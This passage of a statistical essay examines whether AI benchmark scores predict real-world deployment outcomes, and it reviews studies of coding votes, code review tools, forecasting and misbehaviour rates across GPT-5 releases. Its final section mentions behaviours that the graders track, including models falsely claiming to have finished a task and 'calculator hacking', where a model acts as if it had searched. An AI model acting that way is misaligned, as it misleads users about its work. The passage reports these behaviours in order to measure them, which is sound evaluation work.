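Li and Ni prove that estimating the reliabilities from separate data does not avoid this. Even when both estimates are positive, the correction's average squared error is infinite, because an estimate can be arbitrarily close to zero. Such estimates become rare as the number of units grows, so in practice the problem is worst with few units and low reliability. A deployment study has few units, because its units are releases.

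Li and Ni's rule first tests whether each reliability is significantly above zero at the 10% level. If either is not, the analyst reports the uncorrected correlation and states that it is uncorrected. If both are, the analyst divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates, which makes the correction smaller. When the noise is much larger for high scores than for low ones, or the reverse, the analyst also computes a bootstrap bound and uses the larger of the two bounds. The rule does not correct for shared error, so the observed correlation should come from separate runs when errors from the same run are related or there are only one or two runs.

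Suppose the reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 in the example were estimated from two halves of each measure across twelve releases. Both pass the test, though 0.6 passes narrowly. Their upper bounds are about 0.91 and 0.82, so the rule raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.70, while Spearman's correction raises it to 0.87. With two halves and twelve releases, the rule can multiply a correlation by at most about 1.26.

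Even this cautious correction seems to help little in small samples. In the smallest sample that Li and Ni simulated, with 20 units and reliabilities of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected in 94% of runs. Its mean squared error was 0.16, the same as with no correction, while Spearman's correction, cut off at 1 and −1, had an error of 0.69. With 50 units and reliabilities of 0.5, the rule reduced the error only from 0.060 to 0.055. It helped substantially with 500 units, reducing the error from 0.105 to 0.048 at a reliability of 0.2. A study of a dozen releases should therefore report the uncorrected correlation as its result, and can add a table like the one above to show what different assumptions would imply.

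A correction also adds no evidence that a relationship exists. It stretches both ends of the confidence interval by the same factor, so the interval from −0.02 to 0.89 becomes −0.03 to 1.28, and in practice stops at 1. This still treats the reliabilities as known. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, gives a variance for the corrected correlation that includes their uncertainty:

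(s² + ¼ × r² × (s₁²/R₁² + s₂²/R₂²)) / (R₁ × R₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, s is its standard error, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two reliabilities. In the example, the standard error of the corrected value rises from 0.28 to 0.33. Moss tested the formula on samples of 100 or more, so for twelve releases it gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty that the usual calculation leaves out.

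### Averaging ten benchmarks

A natural response to a noisy benchmark is to average several. This works if their errors are independent. If k benchmarks have errors of equal size, and every pair of errors correlates at c, the average is only as precise as an average of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

benchmarks with independent errors. For ten benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such benchmarks would be worth 1.98, and no number would be worth more than 2, because averaging cannot cancel the part of the error that all of them have in common.

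In the twelve-release example, suppose we add nine benchmarks that measure the same ability as the original, and each of the ten has a reliability of 0.80. If their errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of 0.98, and the expected correlation with the outcome would rise from 0.60 to 0.66. If their errors correlated at 0.5, the reliability would be 0.88 and the expected correlation 0.63. Both gains are small because the outcome is the less reliable measure. Even a perfect benchmark would raise the expected correlation only to 0.67, whereas quadrupling the number of users raised it to 0.72.

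Averaging benchmarks can also make shared error worse. If all ten use the same grader as the deployment outcome, averaging reduces their separate errors but not the grader's bias, which then makes up a larger share of the remaining error. A second benchmark with a different grader, a different format and independently written questions is more useful than several more of the same type.

To use the formula, an analyst needs to know how strongly the errors correlate, which is hard to find out. Benchmark scores correlate strongly, but much of that correlation may come from real differences in ability.

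### Shared error or shared ability?

The most detailed recent analysis of how benchmarks overlap is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which uses a July 6, 2026 copy of a public leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis. After Zhu dropped model configurations with too few scores, 421 remained across twelve benchmarks, and 96 of these had scores on all twelve. Four of the benchmarks are economic, meaning they imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The others test things like scientific knowledge, coding and following instructions. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively across the 96 configurations, with an average correlation of 0.79.

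Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why the benchmarks correlate. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor (R² = 0.505). After adjusting for date, the factor's share was 59.6%, but the interval around this 14.9-point drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7, so it is unclear whether the adjustment lowered the share. Counting each base model only once left 89 models and raised the first factor's share to 90.2%.

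Zhu then used two tests to check whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. One was a structural test of whether they form a separate factor, and they did not. Zhu had decided in advance to keep a factor only if it accounted for more variation than random data would produce, and only the first factor did, with or without the adjustment for date. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but the evidence for that grouping was imprecise.

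One test predicted scores on each of twelve economic benchmarks from scores on the other eleven. A plain average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where scores have a variance of 1. By this test, the benchmarks contain information that a single overall score does not capture.

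The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a second dimension can be too weak to pass the structural test with 96 configurations and still improve predictions a little. But the three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than a single average did, so the improvement doesn't suggest that economic benchmarks in particular measure a separate ability. The result held for the two linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed for two methods based on decision trees. For someone choosing a model, the main finding is that a simple average contains most of the information on such a leaderboard.

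Neither test can show why the benchmarks agree. The first factor could be general ability, but one company ran all twelve benchmarks with the same software. A model that works badly with that software would lose points on many of them, and factor analysis would count this as common variation too. Zhu also notes that both tests use only leaderboard scores, so they cannot show whether the scores predict performance on real professional work.

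Separating ability from shared error requires benchmarks that measure the same thing in different ways. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came close to this by running 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers wanted to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely distinguished the models or had formatting problems, then examined how the other 48 ranked the models.

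Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than testing the same concept did, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. The formats were multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers marked by an AI grader. When the researchers distinguished only between AI-graded benchmarks and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared. One multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the AI-graded tests of refusal. Similarly, a bias benchmark's results for race and for gender agreed more with each other than two different bias benchmarks' results for gender did.

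This is good evidence that the way a benchmark is built affects how it ranks models. It doesn't prove that the AI graders were wrong in the same way, because writing a good free-form answer may be a separate ability that benefits real users. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability before comparing the benchmarks. General ability probably explains why they found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can get this wrong through prejudice or poor reasoning.

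Shared ability is a real signal for predicting deployment, and removing it from the data, like adjusting for release date, can discard information a buyer wants. Shared error helps prediction only while the shared grader or prompts stay the same. The best check is to change them, for example by having a second grader, preferably from another developer, or a sample of people rescore the same outcomes. If the correlation with the benchmark then drops sharply, much of it came from the first grader. If it persists with a new grader, new prompts and a new format, ability is the more likely explanation. Outcomes that involve no grader, such as whether programmers accept a suggestion, avoid the problem of shared grader error.

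### Trying many benchmarks on the same releases

A developer can compute dozens of benchmark scores for the same twelve releases. Testing them all against the outcome and reporting only the best is an easy way to find a relationship that isn't there. If 20 benchmarks are unrelated to the outcome and to one another, the chance that at least one reaches p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. With twelve releases, the highest rho among the 20 would average about 0.55, nearly as high as the 0.60 in the example.

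Real benchmarks overlap, so 20 of them count as fewer than 20 independent tests. If each pair correlated at 0.79, the average that Zhu found, the chance of at least one false positive would be roughly 23%, still more than four times the nominal 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 benchmarks, the threshold becomes 0.0025, and a study of twelve releases would need a rho of about 0.8. This is too strict for overlapping benchmarks. A permutation test is better. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the outcomes, records the highest correlation among all the benchmarks each time, and compares the highest correlation in the real data with those.

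The count should include every score the analyst would have been willing to report. Each additional subscore, prompt setting, way of weighting an average or alternative outcome is another chance for a lucky match.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, show how misleading it can be to search many benchmarks for the best predictor. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability index and checked how well it predicted models' time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The index had an R² of 0.85. FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, alone had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough models to test, the median R² was 0.62.

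Six single benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models, about half as many as the index. Ho and colleagues warn that very high correlations are much easier to get with few data points. They also fitted each line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, so the figure for FrontierMath may be based on only about four models. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that a mathematics test predicts almost perfectly how long a task a model can handle.

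### Comparing two benchmarks on the same releases

Suppose benchmark A correlates with the outcome at 0.60 across the twelve releases and benchmark B at 0.30. The usual test for comparing two correlations assumes they come from separate samples. These two come from the same releases and involve the same outcome, so they tend to be too high or too low together, and the difference between them is more precise than the test assumes.

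The statistician E. J. Williams published a test for this situation in 1959. With r₁ and r₂ for the two benchmarks' correlations with the outcome, and r₁₂ for their correlation with each other, it is

t = (r₁ − r₂) × √((n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / (2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³))

where n is the number of releases, m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and

D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂

The analyst compares the result with a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. If A and B correlate at 0.79, t is 1.85 and the p-value is about 0.10. Twelve releases are therefore too few to establish that A predicts better, even though its correlation is twice B's. B's correlation would have to be 0.25 or lower for the difference to be significant.

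Steiger's test, from 1980, converts both correlations to Fisher's z scale first. The difference between them has a standard error of

√((2 − 2c) / (n − 3))

where c is the estimated correlation between the two z values and depends on r₁, r₂ and r₁₂. In the example c is 0.74, the difference is 0.38 and its standard error is 0.24. The p-value is 0.11, close to the result of Williams's test.

A given difference between two benchmarks' correlations with the outcome is easier to detect when the benchmarks correlate more strongly with each other. If A and B correlated at only 0.40, the p-value from Williams's test would rise from 0.10 to 0.34. But benchmarks that rank models similarly also tend to have similar correlations with the outcome, so the difference to detect is usually small. When the benchmarks correlate at 0.79, it takes about 25 releases to distinguish outcome correlations of 0.60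 and 0.30 with 80% power, and more than 200 to distinguish 0.60 and 0.50. There are therefore too few releases to test most claims that one good benchmark predicts deployment slightly better than another.

Both tests assume that releases are independent and values are normally distributed, so their p-values are approximate for rank correlations across a dozen releases. Including releases from the same family weakens the evidence further. The resampling that Gevers and Daelemans used does not assume normality, but it is unreliable with so few releases.

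These tests also cannot show why one benchmark has the higher correlation. Suppose A and B measure ability equally well, but A uses the same grader as the outcome. With the reliabilities from the example and an error correlation of 0.5, the shared grader alone would raise A's correlation by 0.14. With enough releases, either test would identify A as the better predictor, but its advantage would disappear if someone measured the outcome with a different grader.

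## What comparisons with real users and developers found

Several studies have compared benchmark results with votes, ratings or actions from real users and developers, the largest covering 11 systems. Two comparisons of 12 to 20 systems are often cited alongside these studies but do not measure use. Where a study gives no interval for its correlation, the interval below comes from the earlier formula. That formula treats systems as independent, so most of these intervals are too narrow.

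### Votes from programmers

Chi and colleagues ranked ten models from seven developers by programmers' votes in a code editor, then compared this ranking with five others. Two were the general and coding rankings from the voting site Chatbot Arena. The other three came from LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, static benchmarks with fixed problems and no users. Each of these covers at least eight of the ten models, so the table gives intervals for both eight and ten models.

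| Ranking compared with Copilot Arena | Rho | 95% interval, ten models | 95% interval, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 0.62 | −0.08 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.93 |
| Chatbot Arena, general | 0.48 | −0.25 to 0.86 | −0.38 to 0.90 |
| Static benchmark with the highest rho | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69 | −0.65 to 0.75 |
| Static benchmark with the middle rho | −0.10 | −0.69 to 0.57 | −0.75 to 0.65 |
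| Static benchmark with the lowest rho | −0.15 | −0.71 to 0.53 | −0.77 to 0.62 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that human feedback probably captures something that static benchmarks miss. But all the intervals include zero, and even the correlation of 0.62 is below the 0.648 needed for significance with ten models. The intervals around 0.62 and 0.10 overlap from −0.08 to 0.69.

Overlapping intervals don't show whether the two correlations differ. Williams's test could, but it requires the correlation between Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and each static benchmark, which the study doesn't report. If that correlation were 0.5 and all ten models were shared, the p-values for the three differences would be 0.11, 0.02 and 0.01. With eight shared models, they would be 0.18, 0.05 and 0.03. If it were 0.2, none of the differences would be significant even with ten shared models.

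The contrast therefore holds under some plausible assumptions but not others. The evidence for it is weaker still because some of the models are related: Meta, Google and OpenAI each have two in the set. If the product of the two intraclass correlations is 0.6, as in the twelve-release example, the ten models are equivalent to about 7.4 independent ones, and the interval around 0.62 runs from −0.29 to 0.94. The study gives a buyer a reason to look at Chatbot Arena's coding ranking before a static benchmark, but it doesn't prove that static benchmarks are useless for this purpose.

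If the difference is real, the mix of tasks is a likely cause. Only 18% of the code in Copilot Arena was algorithm design, the kind of problem that many coding benchmarks use. Chi and colleagues compared each model's win rates on algorithm problems with those on front-end and back-end work. The win rate changed by more than 16.6 percentage points in 28 of 90 comparisons, against six of 90 when they compared Python with other languages. Another possible cause is that both arenas collect votes, which reflect the same preferences for things about an answer besides its usefulness.

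Noise in the votes is a poor explanation for the contrast. Programmers chose the first of the two completions 86% of the time. The order was random, so this favoured no model, but fewer votes reflected the quality of the completions. Five models in the middle of the ranking also had similar estimated strengths, so their ranks could easily change. Both problems would lower all five correlations, not just those with static benchmarks.

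*BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later platform where users can run the code before they vote. Users cast 4,731 votes on ten models, including four from OpenAI, two from Google and two from Alibaba. With the same product of 0.6, those ten count as only about 5.1 independent models, so a benchmark comparison using them would be even less precise than Copilot Arena's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rank in the same order on both platforms, but three models would do so by chance one time in six.

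Coding agents, which carry out whole tasks over many steps, are harder to compare because each user's next message depends on what the agent has just done. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 58 recorded coding tasks with a simulated user who reacts to the new agent. It scored five models on how much of the original user's work they completed, and penalized them if the simulated user had to send more messages than the real one. The ranking had a tau of 0.80 with Agent Arena, which ranks models from real users' sessions, and 0.60 and 0.53 with two other published rankings.

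With only five models, reversing the order of a single pair is enough to lower tau from 0.80 to 0.60. The p-value for 0.80 is 0.083. The winning agent in the replays also changed with how users gave their instructions, for example whether they gave all the details at the start or only as the work went on. A single ranking of agents may therefore mislead some users.

### Random assignment with two or three models

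Votes and replays compare models on the same request. A randomized experiment in a live product comes closer to what a company wants to know, but each additional model requires its own share of users. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports such experiments with about 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The researchers randomly assigned each new conversation to a model and asked the user for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent finished a piece of work. Users rated only about 5% of sessions, so the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the missing ratings and used the real ones to correct its errors.

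Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 5.9% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one test and 7.8% higher than GPT-5 in another. GPT-5, however, beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks in the comparison. This is good evidence that benchmarks misranked one pair of models for the users of one product, but weak evidence about benchmarks in general, because even a useful benchmark misranks some pairs.

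Chen and colleagues also report correlations, but across seven types of task rather than across models. For each type, they compared the difference in users' ratings between two models with the difference in the models' scores on a matching benchmark. The correlation was 0.66 for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.18 in a table and −0.11 in the text, and call this an "anti-correlation" in the abstract. The correlation calculated from the seven pairs of figures in that table is about 0.30. Which figure is right hardly matters, because seven points leave wide intervals, from −0.82 to 0.66 around −0.18 and from −0.19 to 0.94 around 0.66.

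A correlation across task types could show whether benchmarks identify the kinds of work at which a new model is better, though seven task types are too few to establish that. It would not show whether benchmarks can rank a dozen models, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tested whether a model's benchmark accuracy matches the accuracy of people who use it to answer the same questions. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the knowledge test MMLU. In the main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On the chatbot questions, some workers first tried to answer without help, while others went straight to the chatbot.

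Without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap fell to nine points among people who went straight to the chatbot and to five among those who had first tried the question themselves. Users sometimes left out information that the benchmark would have included, which lowered both models' accuracy. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and had more chances to do so with Llama because it made more.

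When the researchers required the model to answer benchmark questions with a single letter, as many leaderboards do, its accuracy differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when they let it answer freely.

With two models, rho can only be 1 or −1, and the p-value is always 1. The two models ranked in the same order with and without users, but this is no evidence of a correlation. Chang and colleagues report correlations of 0.45 and 0.46 between the model's accuracy alone and with users, but these are across questions, not models. If the two accuracies had differed only by sampling noise, the correlations would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. The benchmark was therefore a poor guide to which questions people would get right with the model's help.

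The shrinking gap is the more useful result for choosing a model. If the gap shrank by the same proportion for two models five points apart on the benchmark, they would be only one or two points apart with users. A study would then have to measure outcomes very precisely to rank such similar models correctly. However, data from two models isn't enough to tell whether the proportion holds elsewhere.

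### Whether developers act on code reviews

*CodeReviewBench* is the largest comparison based on what people did rather than what they preferred. Its more than 500,000 judged pull requests give a precise score for each tool, but only eleven tools appear in both of the rankings Zhang and colleagues compare.

One ranking is based on developers' behaviour and the other on a fixed test, in which experts listed 136 issues in 50 pull requests. Precision is the share of a tool's suggestions that proved useful, meaning that the developer acted on them in the first ranking or that they matched an issue on the experts' list in the second. Recall is the share of issues that the tool found, out of those that developers fixed in the first ranking and those that experts listed in the second. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

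| Measure | Rho across 11 tools | p-value | 95% interval from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.019 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Precision divided by recall | 0.60 | 0.051 | −0.06 to 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.53 | 0.096 | −0.15 to 0.87 |
| F1 | −0.05 | 0.873 | −0.63 to 0.57 |

The study's own bootstrap interval for precision, 0.12 to 0.94, is close to the formula's. Both are too wide to support a choice between two tools with neighbouring ranks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

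Precision was also one of four measures tested, and its p-value of 0.019 is above the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four tests would set. This matters less because there is good reason to expect precision to carry over best. Developers ignore trivial comments and experts leave them off their list, so such comments count against a tool in both rankings.

F1 shows no agreement between the fixed test and real use, although precision and recall both do. This is probably because F1 is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller of its two parts. In real use, precision was on average about one and a half times recall, so F1 mostly reflected recall. On the fixed test, precision was the lower of the two, so F1 mostly reflected precision. Tools that are good at one are often bad at the other, so different tools rank high on F1 in each setting. In real use, for example,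 CodeRabbit came first of 15 on recall and 14th on precision.

Giving recall less weight raised the correlation steadily, from −0.05 for F1 to 0.55, 0.66 and finally 0.69 for precision alone. All four figures come from the same tools, and the correlation would be expected to change gradually as the measure shifts from F1 to precision, so they are not four independent confirmations. The interval for F1 is also wide enough to include moderate agreement.

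The correlation for precision stayed positive whichever of the eleven tools was left out, so no single tool created it, though subsets that overlap so heavily were likely to agree anyway. Qodo fitted worst, ranking fifth on the fixed test and tenth in real use. About two-thirds of its real-use data came from an old version that scored 13 points lower. Excluding Qodo raises rho from 0.69 to 0.78. The reason for excluding it is sound, but Zhang and colleagues found that reason after seeing that Qodo was an exception, so 0.69 is the safer figure.

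Counting the comments that developers act on could still reward easy suggestions over good ones. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had software engineers judge 150 comments without seeing how the developers had responded. Across eleven tools, the share of comments that the engineers said identified a real issue correlated with precision in real use (rho = 0.69). This supports the outcome measure, though some tools had only six or seven comments in the sample.

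Teams also choose their own tools, so a tool may look good because teams use it in easy conditions. The researchers adjusted for nine features of the pull requests and repositories, such as the size of the change and the programming language, but they couldn't adjust for differences that the data don't record. The twelve tools' effects before and after adjustment were correlated, with a rho of 0.86. GitHub Copilot moved from slightly below average to slightly above, apparently because many of its users work alone and respond less to reviews.

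This comparison covers review tools, not individual models. A review tool combines one or more models with software that selects the relevant code and filters the comments, and different tools can use the same model. Zhang and colleagues built a simple review agent and ran it with three combinations of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each combination found 48 of the listed issues, although not the same 48. With a simpler system that sent the code to the model in one step, changing the model shifted recall by up to 15 points and precision by up to 30. How much the model matters depends on the product around it, so a correlation across products doesn't show how well a benchmark would rank the models inside them.

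The researchers' commercial interests are another reason to want a replication. Most of them work at Martian, which maintains the benchmark. Two others work at Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools that the benchmark ranks. The experts' list of issues also builds partly on data from both companies. The researchers disclose this and say they audited and revised the data before using it.

### Before and after a product update

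The same study also compared tools with their own earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues searched each tool's daily F1 score for lasting changes and found eight, in six tools. Five of the eight coincided with updates the vendors had announced. Five of the eight had fixed-test results from before and after the change. In all five of those cases, the fixed-test score moved in the same direction as developers' behaviour, and in four the two changes were within three points of each other.

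The reported p-value of 0.031 is the chance that five coin tosses all come up heads, 1/32. This is a one-sided test, and the two-sided value is 0.063. Coin tosses also understate how often the two measures would agree by chance, because vendors release updates to improve their products. The five changes that matched announcements were all improvements, of 3.8 to 6.1 points, and two of them were to the same tool. Suppose each measure independently had an 80% chance of showing an improvement after an update. They would then agree on any one update 68% of the time, and on all five about 15% of the time. With a 90% chance, they would agree on all five about 37% of the time.

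The close match in size is somewhat better evidence than the match in direction, although a three-point margin is wide for changes of about four to six points. To test direction properly, the study would need to include updates that made a product worse.

Even so, these before-and-after comparisons have the advantage of holding constant much of what differs between products, such as their customers and the repositories they work in. Changes in F1 did agree within a tool, even though F1 did not agree at all across the eleven tools. But these comparisons only show whether the fixed test can detect that a product has improved, which may be easier than ranking products against one another.

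### Forecasts and competition entries

*RehearsalBench* reports the highest correlation in this group of studies, a rho of 0.92 across 12 models, between how accurately models forecast changes in simulated bank call centres and how accurately they forecast the effects of 33 real organizational changes. The real changes included software teams adopting AI tools and call centres changing how they worked. They had already happened, and nobody acted on the forecasts. The result therefore shows that forecasting skill in the simulations carries over to real changes, but not that a company would do better by using the higher-ranked model.

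The reported interval, 0.50 to 0.92, comes from resampling the 33 changes while keeping the models and benchmark scores fixed. The formula, which also accounts for the choice of models, gives 0.67 to 0.98. The models come from six developers, with three each from OpenAI and Anthropic. With the same product of 0.6, they count as about 6.7 independent models, and the interval widens to 0.35 to 0.99. The relationship is therefore fairly certain to be positive, but its strength remains uncertain.

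The choice of changes matters more, since rho falls to 0.73 (interval 0.19 to 0.93) without two changes at one US bank. Records from the same bank were also used to check the simulator behind the benchmark, so these two changes were not fully separate from it. The researchers fixed their criteria for agreement before running the benchmark but settled the final list of 33 changes after its results were available. A separate test of whether the models differed at all in their accuracy on real changes gave a p-value of 0.07.

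The two rankings may also agree partly because of how well models judge their own uncertainty. Models rank higher in both when their forecast ranges are narrow but still contain the true value. The share of ranges containing the true value was correlated between the simulated and the real changes, with a rho of 0.78. The ranking might therefore be less useful than 0.92 suggests to a manager who needs a single best estimate.

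*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares results on two tests but includes no deployment outcomes. It describes a contest to build AI agents for maintaining equipment such as industrial chillers. Of the 149 registered teams, only 20 had a scored entry in the planning track and 13 in the execution track. Teams could see their public test scores while they worked, and the organizers then ran each team's best entry on a hidden test with new kinds of equipment.

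The correlation (rho) between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning (interval 0.31 to 0.88) and −0.13 for execution. Patel and colleagues conclude from the execution result that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden performance. That conclusion is too strong for 13 teams, as they recognize in a later position paper. The correlations do seem to differ between the two tracks, with a p-value of about 0.02 if we treat the tracks as separate samples, though many teams entered both.

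The design of the contest made a low correlation likely. Each test had 11 scenarios, so one scenario was worth 9.1 points, and the 13 execution teams had only five different public scores. If a team succeeds on about half of such scenarios, its score could move by around 15 points by chance, depending on which 11 it gets. All teams had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B, and could change only the prompts or the surrounding workflow. That probably made the entries much closer in ability than a typical set of releases, which lowers the correlation further.

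Picking each team's best public entry added another distortion, because a team's best score partly reflects luck. In planning, the average score fell by 11.3 points from the public test to the hidden one. In execution, it fell by only 1.4 points, but individual teams moved by up to nine places, so the ranking can change a lot even when the average changes little.

### The studies side by side

The table lists the comparisons by number of systems. All intervals are for rho except the one for *SWE-WhatIf*, which is for tau and is at the limit of where the formula applies. The studies reported the intervals for precision in code review and for the execution track, and the rest come from the formula.

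No study in the table measures health outcomes or hours of work saved. The productivity experiments by Merali and by Mozannar and colleagues tested 13 and seven models, respectively. An observed rho of 0.60 would have an interval from 0.02 to 0.88 with 13 models and from −0.36 to 0.94 with seven, so these experiments also include too few models to estimate the correlation precisely.

| Study | Systems | Developers or base models | Outcome | Correlation | 95% interval |
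|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, planning | 20 entries | 1 base model | Hidden test, not deployment | 0.69 | 0.31 to 0.88 |
| Patel and colleagues, execution | 13 entries | 1 base model | Hidden test, not deployment | −0.13 | −0.64 to 0.45 |
| *RehearsalBench* | 12 models | 6 developers | Accuracy in forecasting past changes | 0.92 | 0.67 to 0.98 |
| *RehearsalBench*, without one bank | 12 models | 6 developers | Accuracy in forecasting past changes | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
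| Zhang and colleagues, precision | 11 products | Base models overlap to an unknown extent | Developers act on comments | 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.94 |
| Zhang and colleagues, F1 | 11 products | Base models overlap to an unknown extent | Developers act on comments | −0.05 | −0.63 to 0.57 |
| Chi and colleagues, Chatbot Arena coding | Up to 10 models | 7 developers | Programmers' votes | 0.62 | −0.08 to 0.91 |
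| Chi and colleagues, best static benchmark | 8 to 10 models | Up to 7 developers | Programmers' votes | 0.10 | −0.57 to 0.69, or wider |
| Kim and colleagues, *SWE-WhatIf* | 5 models | 3 developers | Ranking from real users' sessions | 0.80 (tau) | −0.19 to 0.98 |
| Chen and colleagues | 3 models | 2 developers | Users' star ratings | None across models | None |
| Chang and colleagues | 2 models | 2 developers | Accuracy of people using the model | None across models | None |

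## What many behaviours measured on few releases can show

None of the studies in the previous section measured how often models misbehave in real use. OpenAI has measured this for four releases, too few for a rank correlation to reach significance in a two-sided test. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across these releases and compared the forecast rate of each with the actual rate. This produces many more data points, but most of them help little in judging whether the forecasts can rank releases.

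### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method, called deployment simulation, starts from real ChatGPT conversations with the current model. The researchers remove identifying details, pick a user message at random and delete everything after it. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An AI grader checks the replies for each behaviour, such as hateful content, false claims to have finished a task, or "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The share of replies that show a behaviour is its forecast rate. After release, the same grader labels replies from real use.

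The study's roughly 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasting a release requires conversations from an earlier one, so there are forecasts for only the last three. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at its results. The data exclude business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attachments, so the rates are for ordinary chat.

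### Sixty pairs from three releases

Three releases and 20 behaviours make 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates. The Pearson correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. If the pairs were independent, Fisher's formula would give a 95% interval from 0.85 to 0.95. If the sample is instead the three releases, the formula gives no interval, because it divides by n − 3, which is zero.

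The correlation is high largely because some behaviours are far more common than others. The table shows invented rates per 100,000 replies for three behaviours in three releases, P, Q and R.

| Behaviour | Forecast for P, Q, R | Actual rate for P, Q, R | Rho across releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 3, 2 | −1 |
| Occasional | 20, 30, 40 | 40, 30, 20 | −1 |
| Common | 200, 300, 400 | 400, 300, 200 | −1 |

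Across all nine pairs, forecast and actual rates have a correlation of 0.96 on the log scale and a Spearman's rho of 0.80. But the forecasts are right only about which behaviours are common. For every behaviour, a safety team that chose the release with the lowest forecast would get the one with the highest actual rate.

The same problem arises in weather forecasting. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the weather is unpredictable, so the best anyone can do is draw a random forecast from each island's usual climate. Standard scores calculated for both islands together make these forecasts look skilful, and the apparent skill increases with the difference between the two climates. Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each climate separately. Pooling can also reverse the sign of a relationship found within the groups, which is known as Simpson's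 paradox.

The real data have the same structure. Williams and colleagues publish the forecast and actual rates of nine kinds of disallowed content for all three releases. Across these 27 pairs, the log-scale correlation is 0.89, but about 92% of the variation in the actual rates is between behaviours and only 8% is between releases for the same behaviour.

*Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) describes a way to isolate the second part by subtracting each behaviour's own average from its forecasts and from its actual rates, then correlating what remains. For the 27 pairs of forecasts and actual rates, the correlation is −0.05, with an interval from about −0.49 to 0.41. Extremism had the same forecast for every release, so its forecasts don't rank the releases. For the other eight behaviours, the forecasts put two releases in the right order in 13 of 24 comparisons,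 about what chance would give.

A forecast that cannot distinguish releases does nearly as well as the simulation on the pooled measure. Across the 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of 0.88 with the actual rates, while repeating GPT-5.2's rates gives 0.87. Leaving out calculator hacking, where the simulation made its worst error, raises these figures to 0.95 and 0.88. The simulation therefore probably adds some information, but most of the 0.91 correlation would have been there without it.

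### Did the forecasts get the direction of change right?

Comparing the three forecasts with one another is a harsh test because each came from a different set of conversations. GPT-5.1 produced hateful content 20.2 times per 100,000 when it replayed GPT-5's conversations and 37.9 times per 100,000 when it replayed its own. A fairer test is to have the old and new models replay the same conversations, then check whether the rate changes in the same direction as it later did in production.

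The simulation does much better on this test. It correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases, and the predicted and actual changes have a log-scale correlation of about 0.60. For behaviours whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases.
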